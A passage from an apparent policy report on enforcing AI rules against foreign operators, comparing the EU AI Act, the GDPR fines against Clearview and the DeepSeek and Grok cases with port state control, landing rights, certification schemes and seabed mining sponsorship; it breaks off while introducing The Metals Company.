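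The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask the provider to withdraw the model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web says a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation.

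The AI Office also supervises some AI systems, mainly those that come from the same corporate group as the underlying model. For these, the 2026 amendments allow remote inspections and penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to comply. Officials may also enter, search and seal business premises, but only those "located in the Union".

The office may also be too small for the work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

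### A representative inside the Union

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a foreign provider to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. This gives the AI Office, which cannot inspect premises abroad, someone in Europe to question. The representative verifies that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documents for ten years, and answers the AI Office's requests. The office may deal with the representative instead of the provider. Models with openly published weights are exempt if they have a free licence and do not pose systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

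*Article 22* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, will impose a similar duty on foreign providers of high-risk systems starting in December 2027 or August 2028. Their representatives must also give the authorities, on request, any of the system's automatic logs that the provider controls. Investigators would most want these logs after an agent went wrong, but if the agent worked on rented servers, companies outside the provider's control may hold many of them.

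Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that a provider that does not appoint a representative risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. If it still does not comply, the authorities must restrict or prohibit its product. They may also fine the representative. European data protection law also requires some foreign companies to appoint a representative, but in 2021 the High Court in London held that a claimant could not sue a representative for breaches by the company it represented.

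The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, the representative holds documents but controls neither the model nor the provider's money. Second, it must resign if it has reason to believe the provider is breaking the Act, and tell the authorities why. This gives them a useful warning but leaves them with nobody in Europe to question at the very time the provider has become uncooperative.

The gap is larger for operators. Articles 22 and 54 apply to providers, so a foreign firm that only runs an agent built by someone else needs no representative, even if people in Europe use the agent's output every day. The Brazilian firm, for example, would not need one.

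### How well the Act fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three assumptions: that a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company in the supply chain has a distinct role. They find that these assumptions work for many conventional systems but are prone to fail for agents.

In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending-machine shop in its office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them and offered to deliver products in person. A later version did better at Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, but the same system behaved differently once other people were dealing with it. An assessor who had approved it after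 the trial at Anthropic would have learned little about how it would behave in a newsroom.

An agent does not escape the Act by choosing its own servers, because article 2 does not depend on where they are. An agent's use of outside tools raises a harder problem. If an agent starts using a payment service that its provider never tested, the provider's documentation no longer describes the system in use. The provider can blame the deployer for allowing the connection, and the deployer can reply that it did not know about the model's weaknesses. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that agents worsen such information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers.

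Supervision is divided too. If the Canadian model and the Brazilian firm's agent both came under the Act, the AI Office would supervise the model, and a national authority, perhaps the German one, would supervise the agent. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act on a system the office is responsible for, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will, even though an agent can complete thousands of transactions in an afternoon.

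The 2026 amendments mention agents in a list of codes that define which types of system an assessment body is qualified to examine. "Agentic AI" appears there under other emerging technologies "not covered by other codes". Assessment bodies can therefore apply for approval to examine agents, but the code does not specify how to assess a system that acquires new tools while it runs.

### The fines against Clearview

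Clearview AI is a New York company that sells police forces a search engine for faces, built from billions of photographs copied from the internet. European authorities pursued it under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Britain kept largely the same rule after leaving the EU.

| Country | Fine | What else the authority did |
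|---|---|---|
| Italy, February 2022 | €20 million | Ordered Clearview to delete its data on people in Italy and appoint a representative in the Union |
| United Kingdom, May 2022 | About £7.5 million | Ordered deletion, then defended the fine in the tribunals |
| Greece, July 2022 | €20 million | Ordered deletion |
| France, October 2022 | €20 million | Added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied |
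| Netherlands, September 2024 | €30.5 million | Threatened up to €5.1 million more for continued violations |

The fines from the four EU countries total almost €96 million. By the end of 2025, none of the five authorities had publicly reported collecting any of its fine. Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unlawful and unenforceable, and said the company had no place of business or customers in the EU.

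Clearview did appeal in Britain. In October 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine because the company's customers were foreign law-enforcement and security bodies, whose activities it held were outside the law's scope. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that a private company does not escape the law merely because it serves foreign governments, and that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people's behaviour in Britain. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal. More than three years after imposing the fine, the British regulator had not collected any of it.

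Other efforts have targeted individuals. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, it said it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable for violations they knew about and could have stopped. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A criminal case could have more effect than another fine, because the managers could be arrested if they travelled to Europe, as Lieutenant Demons was in Constantinople.

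Regulators could act against Clearview's European customers much more easily than against Clearview itself. In 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using the service unlawfully. A regulator can thus cut off a foreign company's local sales without the company's cooperation. The main problem remained, however, because Clearview could still collect Europeans' photographs for customers elsewhere.

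### Why a fine stops at the border

An authority that wants to collect a fine from a company with no local assets needs help from a court where the company keeps its money. Courts usually refuse, and Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another."

The court defined a penalty more exactly in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892). New York law made company officers liable for a company's debts if they signed a false statement about its finances, and a creditor wanted Maryland's courts to enforce a New York judgment based on that law. The court asked whether the law's purpose was to punish an offence against the public or to give a private person a remedy. Since the money was for the creditor, the rule against enforcing penalties did not apply. Regulatory fines normally do count as penalties under this test because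 the state keeps the money. A model statute that many American states have adopted likewise excludes fines and taxes from the foreign judgments that courts must recognise.

Judges give two main reasons for refusing to collect foreign fines. A fine is an exercise of sovereign power, so collecting it would extend a foreign government's authority into their own country. They would also have to decide which foreign penal laws to help enforce, and some of those laws punish dissent or blasphemy. The drawback of refusing is that a company can ignore a reasonable fine as easily as an oppressive one.

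States can agree to enforce one another's fines. EU members have collected many of one another's under a decision they adopted in 2005, but the EU has no comparable general arrangement with the United States or China. A fine is easier to enforce against a company that has subsidiaries, bank accounts or large revenues in the country that imposes it. OpenAI or Google could hardly leave a European fine unpaid, as Clearview has.

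### Restricting the service: DeepSeek and Grok

A state that cannot collect money from a foreign company can still threaten the company's access to users in that state. In late January 2025, the Italian data protection authority asked the Chinese AI company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

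DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea. In February 2025 it suspended new downloads there after the country's privacy regulator raised concerns, and it acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. The regulator later found that the company had sent users' data to firms in China and the United States without proper consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in late April. The suspension had limited effect because people who already had the app could keep using it and anyone could open the website.

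In Germany, the Berlin data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google in June 2025 as illegal content, because the app sent Germans' data to China without adequate protection. The report required the companies to consider removing the app but left the decision to them.

The Italian order could protect the data of people who used DeepSeek's service, but none of these measures applied to the model itself. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, so a company in Milan could still run a copy on its own computers without sending any data to China.

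DeepSeek did cooperate with Italy's competition regulator, which had opened a separate investigation into whether the company warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. The regulator closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. DeepSeek thus accepted obligations in a country where it had denied operating, though clearer warnings cost far less than changing where it keeps its data.

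The main new case of 2026 involves Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In January the Commission opened a formal investigation into X after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok that month and restored access after X introduced or promised further safeguards. X has users and advertisers in all these places, so it had more to lose than Clearview did. The Commission has begun more gently under the AI Act itself, and The Next Web reports that it is in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic after recent cyber incidents.

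### When obeying one law breaks another

Laws that apply abroad can also overlap, and a company may then have to break one country's law to obey another's. In the best-known example, American prosecutors obtained a warrant in 2013 for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and the company refused to hand them over. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American communications and cloud providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

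Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A company may have another lawful ground for the transfer, but in 2019 the EU's data protection authorities concluded that such a ground would exist only in exceptional cases, such as saving a life. Companies that transfer data unlawfully can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

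Suppose a German insurer runs an AI agent on an American cloud company's servers in Frankfurt, and the FBI suspects the agent of helping with a fraud in Texas. A judge issues a warrant for the agent's logs, which contain German customers' personal details. An American court can hold the cloud company in contempt if it refuses, and a German authority can fine it if it complies without a valid ground under European law. The insurer may not know about the warrant, since American courts can forbid the cloud company to disclose it.

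The cloud company can ask the American judge to weigh Germany's interests against those of the investigation. The CLOUD Act offers a firmer right to object, but only if the other government has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. The EU opened negotiations in 2019 but had no agreement by the end of 2025. The insurer could also encrypt its data and keep the keys, but the agent can't work without reading the data.

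Such conflicts may be rare, but companies cannot rule them out. In June 2025 a senior Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval, but said this had not happened. Putting the servers in orbit would not prevent this, because an American operator would still control the data.

The AI Act could create similar conflicts with Chinese law. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If the AI Office demanded test records that a Chinese developer kept in Hangzhou, the developer might need permission from Chinese authorities to hand them over. A representative in Europe could pass on the demand but not grant that permission.

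### How many countries can enforce across borders

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) offers a rough measure of how ready other governments are. Its researchers examined public records from 24 countries, 13 of them high-income, and assessed cross-border enforcement with six yes-or-no criteria:

1. The national accreditation body belongs to an international recognition arrangement.
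2. The country has a regulatory cooperation agreement or joint statement on AI with another country.
3. It has a way to receive cross-border complaints or disputes about AI.
4. It has taken part in a joint investigation, or exchanged enforcement help or information, since 2024.
5. Its courts or regulators have issued a decision about a foreign AI provider since 2024.
6. It reviews foreign AI services for compliance or controls their access to the market.

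A country that met all six criteria went into the top tier, S. Tier A required both kinds of practical action (the fourth and fifth criteria) and either a complaints channel or a market-access review. Fewer than 30% of the countries, or at most seven, reached either tier, while about two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting AI standards.

The figure is useful but probably overstates how well the high-scoring countries did. The fifth criterion counts a decision against a foreign company whether or not the company obeys it, so Italy's order against DeepSeek would count the same as a fine that a company paid. But the researchers recorded a "no" wherever public evidence was missing, so some countries may have done more than their scores show. The researchers also looked for rules and actions specific to AI, so a country with strong general arrangements for dealing with cross-border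 fraud could still score badly. Such arrangements might help the buyer of the missing machine parts more than an AI law would.

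## Inspecting and refusing entry: port controls and their AI equivalents

Maritime authorities faced a version of the Clearview problem decades ago. Dangerous ships had owners whom coastal states could not reach, and flew the flags of governments that barely supervised them. But the ships had to enter ports to load and unload, and a port is part of a state's territory. Foreign merchant ships have no general right to enter, so the state can set conditions and turn away ships that do not meet them.

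### How port state control works

In March 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. Partly in response, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 on the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), under which they inspect foreign ships and share the results. It now has 28 members, including Canada, although Russia's membership has been suspended since May 2022. Similar agreements exist in most other regions.

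Inspectors check ships against international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions. They hold ships from countries outside a convention to the same standard, so an owner gains nothing by choosing such a flag. The procedure has five steps:

1. A shared database gives each ship a risk profile based on its type, age, flag, management company and past inspections. High-risk ships are due for inspection about every six months and low-risk ships every two to three years, but a collision or a complaint can bring an inspection forward.
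2. An officer goes aboard, checks the certificates and looks over the ship. If there are clear grounds to suspect something worse, the officer inspects it in more detail.
3. If the defects are clearly dangerous to the crew, the ship or the environment, the officer detains the ship.
4. The owner repairs it, either in the port or at an agreed repair yard elsewhere.
5. If a ship collects repeated detentions, sails without permission or fails to arrive at the yard, the members ban it from all their ports. A first ban for repeated detentions lasts at least three months, and later ones last longer.

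According to *Port State Control* (2026), Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found defects in 9,879 of them. They detained ships in 688 inspections, or 4.18%, up from 3.86% in 2023. They issued only 19 bans, though this was the most since before the pandemic. Of the 45 bans in the last three years, 33 followed repeated detentions and 11 followed a failure to reach the repair yard. Bans are probably rare because a detained ship earns nothing while it waits, so most owners have enough reason to repair it.

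### The formula that ranks flags

The Paris MoU also sorts flags into white, grey and black lists. The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) sets two limits on the number of detentions over three years:

Black limit = N × p + 0.5 + z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

White limit = N × p − 0.5 − z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

N is the number of inspections of ships under the flag, and p is the benchmark detention rate of 7%. The square root measures how much the number of detentions would vary by chance if the flag's true rate were 7%. Setting z to 1.645 gives 95% certainty, and the 0.5 adjusts for detentions being whole numbers.

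For a flag with 200 inspections, the expected number of detentions is 200 × 0.07 = 14. The square root of 14 × 0.93 is about 3.61, and 1.645 times that is 5.94. The black limit is therefore 14 + 0.5 + 5.94 = 20.44, and the white limit is 14 − 0.5 − 5.94 = 7.56. A flag with 21 or more detentions goes on the black list, one with seven or fewer goes on the white list, and any other goes on the grey list. Tanzania had 59 detentions in 205 inspections from 2023 to 2025.

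The 7% yardstick is generous, since the average detention rate is about 4%. Panama's rate over the three years was 5.9%, yet it is on the white list of 40 flags, along with Liberia and the Marshall Islands. The grey list has 19 flags and the black list has ten. The Paris MoU plans to replace the method in July 2027.

A ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list, and ships under grey or black flags face bans after repeated detentions. Open registries have an incentive to tolerate bad ships because they collect fees from them. These rules partly correct that incentive, because a registry that admits too many bad ships makes its flag less attractive to every other owner.

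### Tankers that avoid the ports

The system has much less effect on owners who do not need the members' ports. Since 2022 Russia has assembled a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners to carry its oil despite Western sanctions. Many of these tankers load in Russia, pass through the Baltic and the English Channel without stopping, and unload in countries that do not apply the sanctions, such as India and China. The Paris MoU acknowledges that ships passing through "fall outside our regular risk-based port State control system". Inspectors in an Indian port could still detain a tanker for faulty fire doors, but they have no duty to stop it for carrying Russian oil.

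Many of these tankers also change flags quickly or fly false ones. During 2025, more than 300 tankers in the sanctioned Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan trades switched to fraudulent flags, often after several earlier changes, according to the maritime-analytics company Windward. 20Cube's *False flag vessel operations reach record levels in 2026* (2026) reports that the International Maritime Organization's database listed 580 falsely flagged ships by summer 2026, up from 470 at the end of 2025. Windward found 22 fraudulent registries. Some tankers used the flags of Syria or Myanmar, although Windward says neither country runs an international ship registry.

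A false flag is risky for the owner, because article 110 of UNCLOS allows a navy to board a ship on the high seas if it reasonably suspects that the ship has no nationality. European governments have increasingly used this power. Duane Morris' *Round up of sanctions-related European vessel seizures* (2026) lists five seizures in 2025 and six in the first ten weeks of 2026, not all of them tankers. In January 2026 fourteen states warned that they might board and seize such ships. By 25 June European states had seized nine suspected shadow-fleet tankers that year, including four seized by France, according to Reuters' *France Seizes ‘Shadow Fleet’ Tanker, Stepping Up Pressure on Russia* (2026).

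Owners can face severe consequences. Belgium demanded €10 million in bail for the Ethera, which it boarded in March with French help. The Kyiv Independent reports that Swedish courts agreed that the Caffa, a ship carrying grain from occupied Ukraine, should go to Kyiv along with its cargo. Both ships flew the flag of Guinea. On 14 June British marines boarded the Smyrtos in the Channel. The ship was carrying some 700,000 barrels of Russian crude and flew the flag of Cameroon, which is last on the Paris black list, with 44 detentions in 138 inspections.

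Owners responded by finding a flag that navies would respect. Schuler's *Western Seizures Drive Sanctioned Tankers Back to Russian Registry* (2026) reported that Windward, in February, expected at least 120 falsely flagged tankers to move to Russia's own register in the coming months. About 60 did so in the first half of the year. *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, explains that reflagging removes the best legal ground for boarding a ship, which is that it is stateless or falsely flagged. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* reports that some tankers have also crossed the Channel with military escorts.

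This partly succeeded. Russia had kept the tankers off its register to avoid direct responsibility for them, and it now has a flag state's duties for those that have joined the register. But the tankers still carry oil, and they are now harder for anyone else to stop. Europe is also trying to get flag states' consent to inspections in advance. *The results and limits of European states' interventions against the Russian shadow fleet*, from the Polish institute PISM, reports that EU diplomats began talks in 2026 with the states whose flags these ships use, to make inspections on the high seas easier.

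### What serves as a port for AI

An AI operator depends on several suppliers, each of which can refuse to serve it, but no single place has the same power over an operator that a port has over a cargo ship.

| What the operator needs | Who controls it | What refusal would do | How the operator could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | A few designers and manufacturers, under government export rules | Limit new computing capacity, but leave chips already sold untouched | Buy through intermediaries, rent chips abroad or use less advanced ones |
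| Cloud computing | Large, mostly American and Chinese companies | Stop an agent immediately, if the company can identify it | Move to another host or buy servers |
| App stores | Apple and Google on most phones | Stop most new downloads in a country | Offer the service on a website |
| Payments | Card networks and banks, under financial regulation | Prevent the agent from making or taking ordinary payments | Use cryptocurrency or another company's account |
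| Internet access | Telecommunications companies, under national law | Block the service for most users in one country | Change addresses, or rely on users to disguise their location |
| Radio spectrum and ground stations | National regulators, and the owners of the stations | Cut off hardware in orbit or at sea | Send the data down in another country |

Governments have the most control over chips before they are sold. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China the previous year. A cloud company can act later and more precisely, by cutting off a customer who is already causing harm, but it has to know who the customer is. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities.

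The case of Nayara Energy shows how strong this power is and the resentment it causes. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email and other services. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider and sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The EU's decision had reached a company in India through an American supplier, even though India did not recognise the sanctions. The effect was brief because Nayara could find a substitute and Microsoft had a business in India to protect.

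App stores have less power over agents than over chatbots. The removal of DeepSeek's app from app stores in Italy kept new users from installing it on their phones, but a company can run purchasing agents on its own servers without an app.

Payment networks may be the best control point for agents that trade. They can refuse an operator's future business and sometimes undo the harm. If the Japanese buyer of the missing machine parts had paid the deposit by card, the buyer's bank could probably have reversed the payment without a court case in Brazil. But payment companies can also punish lawful activity. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American diplomatic cables, although no court had ordered them to. WikiLeaks put the loss at 95% of its revenue, but it survived, partly on donations in Bitcoin.

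Internet providers can block an address without the operator's cooperation, but rarely with much precision. In October 2024, Italy's automated system for blocking pirated football broadcasts also blocked part of Google Drive for several hours. Governments can also refuse to license providers. The FCC denied or revoked the authority of five foreign-controlled carriers between 2019 and 2023. But Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, said that many companies on the FCC's security list still operated in the United States or might do so. Another option is to remove an operator's domain name, which is governed by separate rules.

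All these suppliers are better at refusing customers than at inspecting them. A port officer can inspect a ship's engine room, whereas a cloud company normally sees a customer's identity, bills and network traffic but not what the customer's agents are promising to buyers. Looking more closely would mean reading the customer's confidential data. Companies also lack an agreed standard like the one port officers inspect against, and they have no shared record of operators that others have refused.

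The lack of inspections would also make it hard to rank AI operators, or their home countries, the way the Paris MoU ranks flags. That ranking works because it compares detentions with a known number of inspections. Public databases of AI incidents count only harm that someone noticed and reported. A country with 20 reported incidents might have careless operators, or just a large industry and a diligent press.

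### Landing rights and ground stations

Computing hardware in orbit or on the open ocean needs a link to land. A satellite operator that wants to serve users in a country normally needs that government's permission, known as landing rights, as well as a licence for any ground station there. The FCC's *Space Bureau and Office of International Affairs Seek Comment on Satellite Market Access Reciprocity* (2026) describes how the United States has handled this since 1997. For most services, the FCC presumes it should admit a satellite licensed by a World Trade Organization member. Other applicants must show that American satellites have a fair chance to compete in the country that licensed their satellite and in every country it will connect with the United States. Foreign governments have licensed about a quarter of the more than 200 satellite systems the FCC has approved.

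Other countries set conditions too. According to the same notice, Brazil charges foreign operators higher annual fees for landing rights than domestic ones, and Gulf states typically license only locally registered companies. A draft EU law on digital networks would go further. If a non-EU country has filed a satellite's frequencies, that country would have to resolve harmful interference effectively and have "tools for immediate accountability in case of unlawful use". The clause is about radio, but a government could impose a similar condition on computing, for example by requiring an orbital data centre to keep customer records and name someone who can shut an agent down.

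American regulators may retaliate against conditions they consider unfair. In December 2026, the FCC will vote on whether to open a consultation on restricting foreign satellite companies in the same ways their home countries restrict American ones, according to *FCC to Vote on Satellite Reciprocity, Spectrum Sharing* (Neenan, 2026). FCC chairman Brendan Carr complained that some countries apply one set of rules to their own operators and "a very different one" to American providers. *FCC Considers Reciprocal Restrictions on Foreign Satellite Operators Amid US-Europe Tensions* (Faleti, 2026) connects the proposal with disputes over spectrum and licensing.

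The FCC's proposal uses the same kind of control as a port but for a different purpose. A Paris MoU inspector detains a ship for its own defects, whereas under the proposal a French satellite company with a perfect record could lose business in America because of a law passed in Brussels. The proposal could also discourage governments from using landing rights to govern AI. If the EU required American orbital data centres to keep customer records, the United States could demand the same of European ones. The EU's best defence would be to apply the rule equally to its own operators, since Carr's stated complaint is about unequal treatment.

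Landing rights have a more basic weakness when the satellite is a data centre. If Brazil refused landing rights to an American operator, the operator could send its results down to a station in Texas, and Brazilians could reach the service through undersea cables. To block the service, Brazil would have to act through its internet providers or the operator's Brazilian customers. The country with the ground station has much more control, but an operator can build stations in several countries. A station that uses lasers instead of radio still needs a site and a clear sky, but it often needs no spectrum licence, because the main international radio rules stop at 3,000 gigahertz, far below the frequencies of laser light.

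An operator might also use someone else's licence. The FCC is considering rules for "piggybacking", in which one spacecraft communicates on frequencies already authorised for another. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Circulates Draft Weird Space Stuff NPRM to Expand Spectrum Access* notes that the FCC is asking in the draft whether to allow this with foreign spacecraft that have no access to the American market. If the FCC did so without further checks, a company it had turned away could operate under another company's licence.

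Users can defeat a refusal as well. Iran never authorised SpaceX's Starlink internet service, and the board that applies the international radio rules asked the United States and Norway to have the terminals there disabled, but Iranians kept using smuggled ones. Many people outside Iran welcomed this because the government was trying to censor its citizens, but customers of a fraudulent AI agent could get around a refusal in the same way.

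Data centres at sea would depend on a satellite company for their link to shore, and might need a port for repairs. Port officers already inspect unusual structures. In 2025, Paris MoU members inspected drilling rigs and floating oil-production units 23 times and detained none. But neither the conventions that port officers enforce nor the flag state's duties cover AI models on board.

### Certifying whole countries

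Governments could assess the countries responsible for supervising AI operators instead of inspecting each operator. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes that states set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions whose laws and regulators meet minimum standards. Each government would license and supervise its own companies.

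Participating states would enforce certification through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Certification could require a country to adopt both bans, so that it could not earn its certificate and then become a channel for trade with uncertified jurisdictions.

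One model for the plan is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and other governments decide how to respond when that oversight is weak. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's regulator did not meet ICAO's standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. This restriction gave the airlines a strong reason to lobby for a better regulator.

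The other main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. It has about 40 members but assesses some 200 jurisdictions with the help of regional bodies, and publishes a grey list of those with serious weaknesses. Banks treat customers from listed countries with more suspicion, although the list itself does not prohibit business with anyone. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP.

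Both models work best against countries that need access to members' markets more than members need them. The United States is home to many of the leading AI companies, and a White House adviser told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the country would "totally reject" centralised international control of AI. If it stayed outside the scheme, members would have to either ban American AI and everything made with it, or make an exception that destroyed the scheme's credibility. China could present the same choice. FATF already has this weakness. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but never put the country on the grey list.

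Small states would bear much of the burden. A country with few AI companies would still need a law, trained inspectors and regular audits to keep its certificate, and a careful firm in Nairobi would lose its export markets if Kenya lost its certificate. The Paris MoU is more lenient. Its members inspect ships from black-listed countries more often but do not exclude them all. In 2025 they inspected 35 ships under Cameroon's flag and let 23 go without detention. An AI scheme could likewise let a company from an uncertified country seek approval on its own record, with wealthier members paying for the assessment. This would cost more to run, but it would be fairer and give excluded countries less reason to build a rival market.

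The import ban would also be very hard to apply. A customs officer can see which country a machine part came from, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design it. Governments could ask exporters to sign declarations, but checking them would mean examining every supplier's software. Banned countries could also challenge the measure under WTO rules, and its defenders would have to show that it protected safety and not domestic industry. A narrower ban on AI services sold directly from uncertified jurisdictions would be easier to enforce and defend.

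Neither version would keep out a model that anyone can download. Certification could reduce the number of dangerous models that companies publish, if members had to review models before release. But once one uncertified country allowed publication, copies would reach users everywhere, and there would be no shipment for customs to stop or foreign service to block.

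## International permission and inspection: the seabed, the high seas and Antarctica

Certification would leave every government to license its own AI companies. For the deep seabed, states went further and gave an international body the power to refuse a project before it begins. Under a new treaty for the high seas, each state still decides for its own companies but has to show the others how it reached its decision. In Antarctica, where several states claim the same ground, the parties to the Antarctic Treaty opened their bases to each other's inspectors. States designing an international permit for large computing projects, or an inspectorate for data centres, would probably borrow from one of these regimes.

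### From sponsorship to penalty on the seabed

Potato-sized nodules containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on parts of the deep Pacific floor, mainly in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. UNCLOS bars states from owning the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and puts mining there under the International Seabed Authority in Kingston, Jamaica, to which every party to the convention automatically belongs. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026) describes a 36-state Council that supervises the system and a Legal and Technical Commission of 41 elected members that examines applications and monitors contractors.

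A private company can apply only if a state that is party to UNCLOS sponsors it, which means vouching for the company and undertaking to make it follow the rules. The sponsor is normally the state where the company is incorporated. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, UNCLOS requires that state to sponsor it too, but in practice the Authority has accepted incorporation as enough. A subsidiary in a small country can therefore hold a contract even if its parent's home state has made no such commitment. In July 2026, delegates were still discussing what "effective control" should mean.

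The company then submits a plan of work. If the Commission recommends approval, the Council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of its voting groups. An approved plan becomes a 15-year contract with exclusive rights to explore one tract of seabed for one type of mineral.

In return, the contractor reports every year on its work, spending and environmental studies. These reports do reveal problems. In July 2026 the Commission's chair, Sissel Eriksen, told the Council that many contractors had spent far less than projected, and that some had answered questions about their obligations poorly or not at all. The contractors blamed the lack of rules for commercial mining. The Council asked the Secretary-General to keep naming such contractors in the annual report.

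The Authority may also put inspectors aboard a contractor's ships after giving reasonable notice. It can fine a contractor in proportion to the violation, but it can suspend or end a contract only for "serious, persistent and wilful" violations that continue despite warnings, or for defying a binding ruling. Except in emergencies, it must give the contractor a reasonable opportunity to exhaust its remedies in court before enforcing any of these penalties. This procedure is much slower than port inspection, where an officer can detain a ship the same afternoon. It protects companies that have invested for years in one site, but it also lets a contractor with good lawyers keep its rights long after breaking the rules.

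Nobody has yet mined this seabed commercially. Mongabay, an environmental news service, reports that the Authority has been drafting rules for commercial mining since 2014 and has repeatedly missed its deadlines. In 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, invoked a treaty clause that gave the Council two years to finish the rules. That period ended in July 2023, and the Council will next take up the draft in March 2027.

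### What a sponsoring state owes

Nauru also prompted the main ruling on sponsorship. In 2008 it and Tonga sponsored applications by two companies with foreign backers. Nauru then told the Authority that it could not afford to pay for a serious accident, and asked how much of the risk a sponsor carried. The Council put the question to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), and the Chamber gave a unanimous advisory opinion on 1 February 2011.

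UNCLOS makes the sponsoring state responsible for ensuring that its contractor complies. The Chamber read this as a duty of due diligence: the state must use adequate means and do its utmost, but it does not guarantee the result. It must pass laws, set up administrative measures and enforce them, and cannot rely on a private agreement with the company instead. The standard is stricter for riskier activities, and measures that were once diligent enough may become inadequate as knowledge improves. The state also has some duties of its own, including taking precautions, ensuring that the contractor assesses environmental impact, and allowing victims to claim compensation in its courts.

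Nauru had hoped for a lighter standard for developing countries. The Chamber refused because companies would then set up subsidiaries in the least demanding states. It warned against "sponsoring States of convenience", clearly a reference to flags of convenience in ship registration.

The opinion is less demanding about compensation. Suppose a contractor unlawfully causes $500 million of damage and has only $50 million. If the sponsor had proper laws and enforced them, it owes nothing, and $450 million goes unpaid. If it had no such laws, it is liable only for damage that its failure caused, and the claimant has to prove the connection. The Chamber acknowledged this gap and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to cover it.

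### The Metals Company and its two regulators

Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), the companies that Nauru and Tonga sponsored, are now subsidiaries of The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm. Each holds a contract with the Authority to explore for nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. In March 2025, just before the last day of a Council meeting in Kingston, delegates learned that another subsidiary, TMC USA, planned to ask the United States, rather than the Authority, for permission to mine.

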